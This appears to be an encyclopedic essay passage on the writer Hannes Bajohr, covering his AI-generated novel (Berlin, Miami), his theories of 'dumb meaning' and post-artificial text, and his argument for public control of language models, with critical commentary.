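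Bajohr used GPT-J for the first two parts of the novel and GPT-NeoX for the third, according to *&lt;author&gt; = Error 404* (Vejnoska 2025), a Vienna master's thesis that draws on the novel's afterword. Both are open language models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, or weights, and was small even then. Bajohr fine-tuned the models, meaning that he trained them further on a smaller set of texts to give them a particular style. He chose four recent German novels: *Pixeltänzer* by Berit Glanz, *Flexen in Miami* by Joshua Groß, *Realitätsgewitter* by Julia Zange and *Miami Punk* by Juan S. Guse. The critic Elias Kreuzmair had discussed them together as conventional novels about a society in which digital technology is normal, and Bajohr took his title from Kreuzmair's essay. Guse's book, at 640 pages, supplied more than half of the material and influenced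 the style most.

Bajohr typed a letter, a word or often just an opening quotation mark, and the model continued from there, whereas a ChatGPT user might ask for a novel. The model stopped after about 256 tokens, the short strings of characters into which a language model divides text. It could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so he kept the chapters to roughly that length and started each one afresh. He later chose the order of the chapters himself.

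His accounts of how much he edited differ in emphasis but are compatible. In the afterword he wrote that he interfered as little as possible, though he sometimes brought back an earlier motif to help the story along. In Raab's 2023 interview, *Hannes Bajohr*, he said that he kept or discarded the model's sentences one by one and "kept intervening when things got too weird". His editor, David Frühauf, also made corrections. Neither account shows how many sentences he rejected. The novel would be much more his own if he had discarded half of the model's suggestions than if he had kept nearly all of them.

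He told two of the four novelists about the project because he knew them, and did not ask the other two. He considered this legal at the time, since the result was a statistical pastiche and not a copy.

The book has recurring figures but hardly any plot. Two of them are the Kieferling and the Teichenkopf, "Jawling" and "Pondhead" in English, which are somewhere between objects and creatures. In one chapter, a father and child climb to a view over a city. The father is holding the Jawling firmly, and then it is suddenly in the narrator's fist. Elsewhere the time is "half past nine after midnight". Bajohr calls this "surface narration", in which the sentences connect smoothly and sound like a story but don't explain why anything happens. He considered the book a successful experiment because it failed as a novel.

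The experiment shows more about GPT-J than about language models in general. The model's limited memory explains why it forgot earlier chapters. The confusion within a chapter could come from its small size or from its mostly English training data, which Vejnoska also blames for the grammatical mistakes. Later models also work by predicting what comes next, yet they can keep characters and causes consistent over long stories, so statistical prediction itself cannot have been the obstacle. Bajohr had also told Raab that his goal was "to prove that an AI cannot tell a story", and he preferred open models because their results were less predictable. That goal and that preference suited a strange book but not a fair test of whether an AI can tell a story. In *Cohesion Without Coherence*, Bajohr himself wondered whether he would have judged the chapter the same way without knowing how it was produced.

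### Critics and later work

Rausgegangen's event announcement *Panel discussion* calls *(Berlin, Miami)* the first prominent German novel written with an AI. In *Does AI dream of electric books?*, a review for the Goethe-Institut, Nolde found the text "challenging and awkward" and warned that its incoherence could be frustrating. He also thought it might fascinate readers who gave up trying to understand everything, and compared it with Dada and the theatre of the absurd. The Swiss Times' *A meaningful experiment about the limits of artificial intelligence* was favourable and treated the book as an illustration of how little anyone can see inside a language model.

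Other critics have objected to the idea of literature behind such books. *Hannes Bajohr, Simon Roloff*, a review of the two men's 2024 introduction to digital literature, argues that they reduce literary art almost entirely to an autonomous avant-garde and leave out the ordinary novel and the essay. In the discussion *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* (Bajohr, George and Paterno, 2025), the writer Nina George made the related point that people who write a book constantly reflect on what they have written and take responsibility for its characters and language. Bajohr answered that this may be true of conventional novels, but that other traditions work by self-imposed rules, such as rhyme schemes. His answer shows that rules are compatible with literature, but it doesn't address George's point about reflection, because a poet who follows a rhyme scheme still weighs every word. Pointing to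 his own practice of selecting and discarding would have been a better reply.

In early 2024 Bajohr and the poet Ann Cotten asked authors to reflect on language models for a collection, which they published in 2025 as *Schreiben nach KI* ("Writing After AI"). Its 26 pieces appear in an order chosen by a random algorithm. Guse and Groß, whose novels Bajohr had used to make *(Berlin, Miami)*, contributed, as did Montfort and Parrish. One piece is credited jointly to the poet Monika Rinck and ChatGPT.

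The editors used AI to translate some of the English contributions and were unhappy with the results. In *Schreiben nach KI*, Bajohr and Cotten report that the software always used "weitere" ("further") instead of "andere" ("other"), which lost the suggestion that the other things might be different in kind. It also turned Lillian-Yvonne Bertram's playful use of verbs normally reserved for ghosts into solemn statements about ghosts. They found that correcting such a translation took at least as much work as doing it properly from the start. In a note from August 2025, they also suggested that AI development might have plateaued, but the models of 2026 have disproved this.

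## His arguments about meaning, authorship and the control of language models

Bajohr developed his main arguments about language models between 2022 and 2024, when ChatGPT was new and often made mistakes. Some of his claims depend on the weaknesses of the models of that period, while others would apply to any system that learns from text.

### Dumb meaning

In June 2022 Google put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Critics replied that he had projected a mind onto a program. In *Dumb Meaning*, Bajohr (2023) agreed that LaMDA was not conscious, but argued that it handled a limited kind of meaning, which he calls "dumb" because it requires no mind.

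He contrasts LaMDA with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. When a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA put "hate" into a ready-made reply that began "What makes you think I", as it would have done with any other verb between "you" and "me". A program like ELIZA can connect symbols only with other symbols, so their meaning depends on a person who knows what they refer to. The cognitive psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

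Neural networks are different, in Bajohr's view, because they pick up relations among words that nobody entered. A language model represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. The best-known result is

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen).

Suppose that the vector for "king" is (9, 1), "man" is (2, 1), "woman" is (2, 8) and "queen" is (9, 8). Subtracting "man" from "king" gives (7, 0), and adding "woman" gives (9, 8), which is "queen". Real vectors contain far more numbers, and the result is only approximate. The arithmetic captures gender even though nobody programmed it into the model. Models can pick up sexism and racism from their training texts in the same way.

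Bajohr infers from this that meaning comes in degrees. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure held that a sign gets its meaning by differing from other signs. If this is even partly true, a model that captures those differences captures part of the meaning, although it doesn't connect the words to the things they name. Full meaning would require more, such as a body, participation in human social life or an intention to communicate.

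Image generators add a link to the world through pictures. DALL·E 2 relied on a network called CLIP, which its developers trained on pictures and captions from the internet. CLIP turns each picture and caption into a vector, then scores every pair by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. If a photo of a cat has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and the caption "my cat" has (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The caption "a red lorry", at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.18. Training raises the scores of pictures paired with their own captions and lowers the others. The photo also has a causal connection to a real cat, since light from the cat fell on a camera sensor. Bajohr counts this as another kind of dumb meaning, though it still falls well short of understanding what a cat is.

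The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. They accepted that a sufficiently good network might learn which words are similar, but called this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Bajohr agrees that models lack this connection, but he thinks what they do learn still counts as a kind of meaning, because a model can make explicit what was only implicit in its training texts. He acknowledges that this assumes the model finds something new and doesn't merely restate its data. Much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "meaning", but it also matters in practice, because anyone who expects a model to handle only empty form will keep underestimating it.

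By contrast, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that reference to the world is only one, optional part of a word's meaning. Bajohr sympathises, but he thinks they go too far when they credit language models with "rich, causal, and structured internal states", which sounds to him like treating a machine as a person. His objection is more a suspicion than a refutation. Researchers can look for such states by examining a network and altering parts of it, and finding them would not show that the network was conscious.

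Bajohr also wrote that nobody could use this kind of meaning to build an intelligence that could find its way around in the world. He was writing about the systems of 2022, and models now operate computers and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Perhaps relations among signs contain more of the world than he thought. Another explanation, which fits his claim better, is that the newer models may have gained something from training on the results of their own actions that text alone could not have given them.

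### Post-artificial text

Bajohr gave the Walter Höllerer Lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 8 December 2022, about a week after the release of ChatGPT. He discussed what readers assume about a text when they know nothing about its origin.

Bajohr took the terms "natural" and "artificial" poetry from the philosopher Max Bense, who distinguished them in 1962. In natural poetry, a person's consciousness connects words with the world, while artificial poetry comes from carrying out a rule. Bense's student Theo Lutz had already generated sentences on a Zuse Z22 computer in 1959, using words from Kafka's *The Castle*. The following year, Lutz printed a computer-generated Christmas poem in a youth magazine under the name "electronus", without explanation. Only one reader recognised it as computer poetry. Another complained about modern poets, a third was glad to see something modern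 at last, and a fourth didn't understand the poem but felt that there was something behind it.

In *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, a revised version of the lecture, Bajohr (2024) concludes that readers expect an unknown text to come from a human being who wants to say something. If the text is literary, they also expect an author. The scholar Leah Henrickson holds that readers need to assume only an intention, which doesn't have to be human. Bajohr replies that humans are the only full social agents anyone knows, and that people often infer an intention from signs of humanness.

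He supports this with the case of @horse_ebooks, a Twitter account that many people around 2011 took for a broken advertising bot. They loved its accidental wit, in lines such as "Everything happens so much". When they found out that a group of artists had written the lines, many felt let down. The words had not changed, so their origin clearly mattered. But readers had learned of an intention as well as a human writer, so the case cannot settle the disagreement with Henrickson.

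Bajohr thinks this expectation is now giving way to doubt. People have long played along with machines they know are not human, such as the voice assistant Siri. The media scholar Simone Natale calls this "banal deception". Playing along becomes harder as the machines improve. The journalist John Seabrook was writing to his son that he was pleased about something when Gmail suggested "proud of you" instead, and for a moment he felt that the software was a more thoughtful father than he was. Doubt is also more serious with a love letter, which the sender is supposed to mean, than with an advertisement, whose author may not matter to the reader.

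The last step in Bajohr's argument is the most speculative. He believes that people cannot bear permanent doubt about whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and he sees no reliable way to remove that doubt, because someone can always get round a watermark or a detection program. He therefore expects many readers to stop asking and to consider only the content. He calls texts read this way post-artificial, and also uses the term for texts in which human and machine writing can no longer be separated. Few people wonder who wrote a street sign or a weather forecast, and he expects this indifference to spread to brochures, blogs and even newspaper articles.

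He expects literature to change more slowly, starting with genre fiction. One of his examples is Jennifer Lepp, who was writing a fantasy novel every 49 days with an AI program's help. Memoirs might hold out because readers value them as accounts of a real life, and experimental writers might use language a model is unlikely to produce. Publishers might sell books as "guaranteed human-made". Digital literature could also resist by showing readers what the machine did. Mattis Kuhn printed his source code and training data along with his model's output.

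However, people who are in doubt can rely on sources they trust instead of ceasing to care. Most shoppers cannot recognise a good forged banknote, but they still mind being given one, and they trust a bank more than a stranger. Readers can similarly rely on a newspaper or a friend they know. Bajohr's own idea of a "human-made" label implies that some readers would pay more for human writing even as others lost interest in whether a human wrote it. His prediction is therefore more convincing for weather forecasts than for personal letters.

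Blind tests, in which readers try to tell human from machine writing, cannot show whether readers will stop caring about a text's origin. Bajohr finds them of little use because they assume that the distinction matters, which he questions. A reader can fail such a test and still feel cheated afterwards. In 2016, an AI-generated text convinced the jury in the first round of a Japanese literary prize, but the public reacted with scorn. A better experiment would record whether readers ask about a text's origin without prompting, then tell them and see whether their opinion changes. Researchers would have to repeat it over several years, because Bajohr is predicting a change of habit. The reactions he collected come from people who still cared, but most of them concern art and literature, where he expects readers to become indifferent later than elsewhere.

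He also describes an extreme case, a "Last Model" trained on all the text humans have written. Later models would have to learn from the output of earlier ones, which would average away new words and odd phrases until the language stopped changing. Bajohr calls this a deliberate exaggeration. It would happen only if developers trained models on machine-generated text without selecting it.

Several technical remarks in the 2024 version are out of date. Bajohr thought that AI was not yet ready to generate entire novels. In a note he repeats an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that errors must accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

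P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. The calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, but current models often check and correct their work. Such corrections don't weaken Bajohr's main argument, because better machine writing gives readers more reason to wonder where a text came from.

### Tools or agents

In a short essay, *Große Sprachmodelle* ("Large Language Models"), Bajohr (2024) treats language models as tools, mainly because people currently use them that way. He begins with reading, where a model's summary can help someone decide whether an essay is worth the time. This works well for empirical social science but badly for most poetry.

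Bajohr points out that an email sender can have a model turn a few notes into a full message, and the recipient can have another model turn it back into notes. This reverses the usual engineering practice of compressing a message before sending it and expanding it on arrival. He describes such tools as a relief from the "textual-absolute", a term that recalls Blumenberg's "absolutism of reality" but refers to an overwhelming amount of text. He thinks the tools help writers most with texts that nobody enjoys, such as grant applications and final reports.

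Writing literature with language models makes Bajohr less sure that "tool" is the right word for them. While he was generating *(Berlin, Miami)*, the text seemed to push in a certain direction, and he compares the experience to surfing and riding. Because a surfboard is not an agent and it would be wrong to call a horse a tool, he suggests that language models may be a third kind of thing that still needs a name.

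In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reject the idea of large models as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have learned. The comparison suits Bajohr's example of summaries, but it is less helpful for models that work through a long task without supervision, since no book or search engine does that.

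### Private control and expropriation

Bajohr made his most political argument in the 2023 essay "Whoever Controls Language Models Controls Politics". Merkur published the German version, *Wer die Sprachmodelle beherrscht, beherrscht auch die Politik*, and *Training the Archive*, a collection on AI and art, reprinted the essay in 2024.

He starts with the rising cost of language models, which had become better but more expensive as developers used more data. He thought that only a handful of companies might keep competing. Domination by a few firms would be a concern in any market, but these firms sell language, which citizens need to work out what they want politically.

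Bajohr then argues that no model can be neutral. The texts it learns from contain prejudices, and a company that blocks some of its answers or removes texts before training has to decide what a better result would be, which depends on an idea of how society should look. He mainly objects to leaving that decision to companies, which answer to their shareholders. He calls their power "private government", a term he borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. If most writing passes through their models, he argues, the companies will have made part of a political choice before anyone starts to debate it.

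More competition between language models would not satisfy Bajohr. In 2023 the computer scientist David Rozado created RightWingGPT to show that a model could lean right as well as left. The American statesman James Madison had hoped that having many factions would prevent any one from dominating, but Bajohr thinks that many partisan models would only reinforce what their users already believed, and that the factions would no longer talk to each other.

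He also draws on Shklar's account of the sense of injustice, rather than her liberalism of fear. Sometimes nobody else recognises an injustice until its victims name it. Women suffered sexual harassment at work, for example, long before there was a common term for it. A democracy therefore has to listen to complaints that fit none of its existing categories. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "epistemic injustice" when people go unheard and so cannot change what others count as unjust. Bajohr calls language models machines of epistemic injustice because they turn patterns in old texts into norms for the future and are hard to change after training.

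Bajohr concludes that the public should control AI systems if they become part of the public sphere or of political infrastructure. Boucher, a blogger who welcomed the essay, quotes him as saying that the last resort would be "communization – in other words, expropriation". Bajohr acknowledges how this sounds by adding "horribile dictu", Latin for "horrible to say".

There is good evidence that language models can influence political opinion. A study that Olejnik quotes on his blog found that conversations with them could change how people in three countries with different electoral systems intended to vote. This finding is narrower than Bajohr's claim that models could shape the language of politics in general, but it makes that claim easier to believe.

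Bajohr's prediction about the market has held up less well. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, recalls that ChatGPT first reminded him of a tank. George Orwell had argued that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while rifles favour democracy. Today the best models that anyone can download are only some months behind the leaders, which makes them more like rifles than Bajohr expected. Bajohr had already answered this point in 2023, arguing that most people would still choose a finished product that a large company maintains. The companies also replace their models often, so an outdated norm need not stay in place for long, although the companies still decide what replaces it.

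State control carries its own danger. In *How Government Control of Media Influences Large Language Models*, Roberts presents six studies that she did with Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and others, using China as the case study. They show that governments which control the media already influence what models write, because the models learn from those media. The finding supports Bajohr's view that training data is political. It also shows that private ownership of a model doesn't prevent a state from influencing it. But a government that also owned the model could choose the training texts and filter the answers, and citizens would be even less likely to notice. Expropriation would therefore require an independent body to run the models and courts that could overrule the government.

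A milder remedy is for the state to offer its own model and leave the private ones alone. *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues for public funding without public control of chip factories or data centres, and accepts that the result might be of lower quality. It also says the government could buy or license models from private companies. A public model would give people an alternative whose makers answered to voters, without giving the state a monopoly. It would do less about the power of private companies if most people kept using their products, which is the situation Bajohr was worried about.

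### Extinction risk and recent work

Bajohr wrote the political essay partly in response to an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and many AI researchers, asked for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest models and warned that people might lose control of civilisation. Bajohr accepted their concern about propaganda but called the rest apocalyptic fantasy. He argued that ChatGPT was far below human level, and that talk of catastrophe helps companies by making their products seem powerful. He also criticised longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live in the future, for caring more about hostile machines than about poverty or climate change.

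These objections are weaker than his argument about ownership. The first concerned the models of 2023 and has little bearing on later ones. A warning can be true even if it is useful to a company, and some of the people who gave it wanted the opposite of what the companies wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose article Bajohr cites as especially alarmist, called for shutting down AI development. People can also hold both concerns, since an unaccountable company would be a problem under either.

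Bajohr's remarks on filtering touch on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because he insists that somebody has to choose the values. His argument leaves open the separate technical question of whether developers can make a powerful model follow those values.

In 2024 Bajohr was still "apprehensive" about large models because of their ties to business interests. He was also preparing *Thinking with AI*, a collection whose subtitle describes AI as an "intuition pump for the humanities". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "intuition pump" for thought experiments that bring out what people already believe. "Dumb Meaning" had used AI in much this way, to find out what scholars mean by "meaning". Bajohr's *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025) and his Stanford talk of January 2026 are likewise more about how people read and understand machine writing than about who should own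 the machines.
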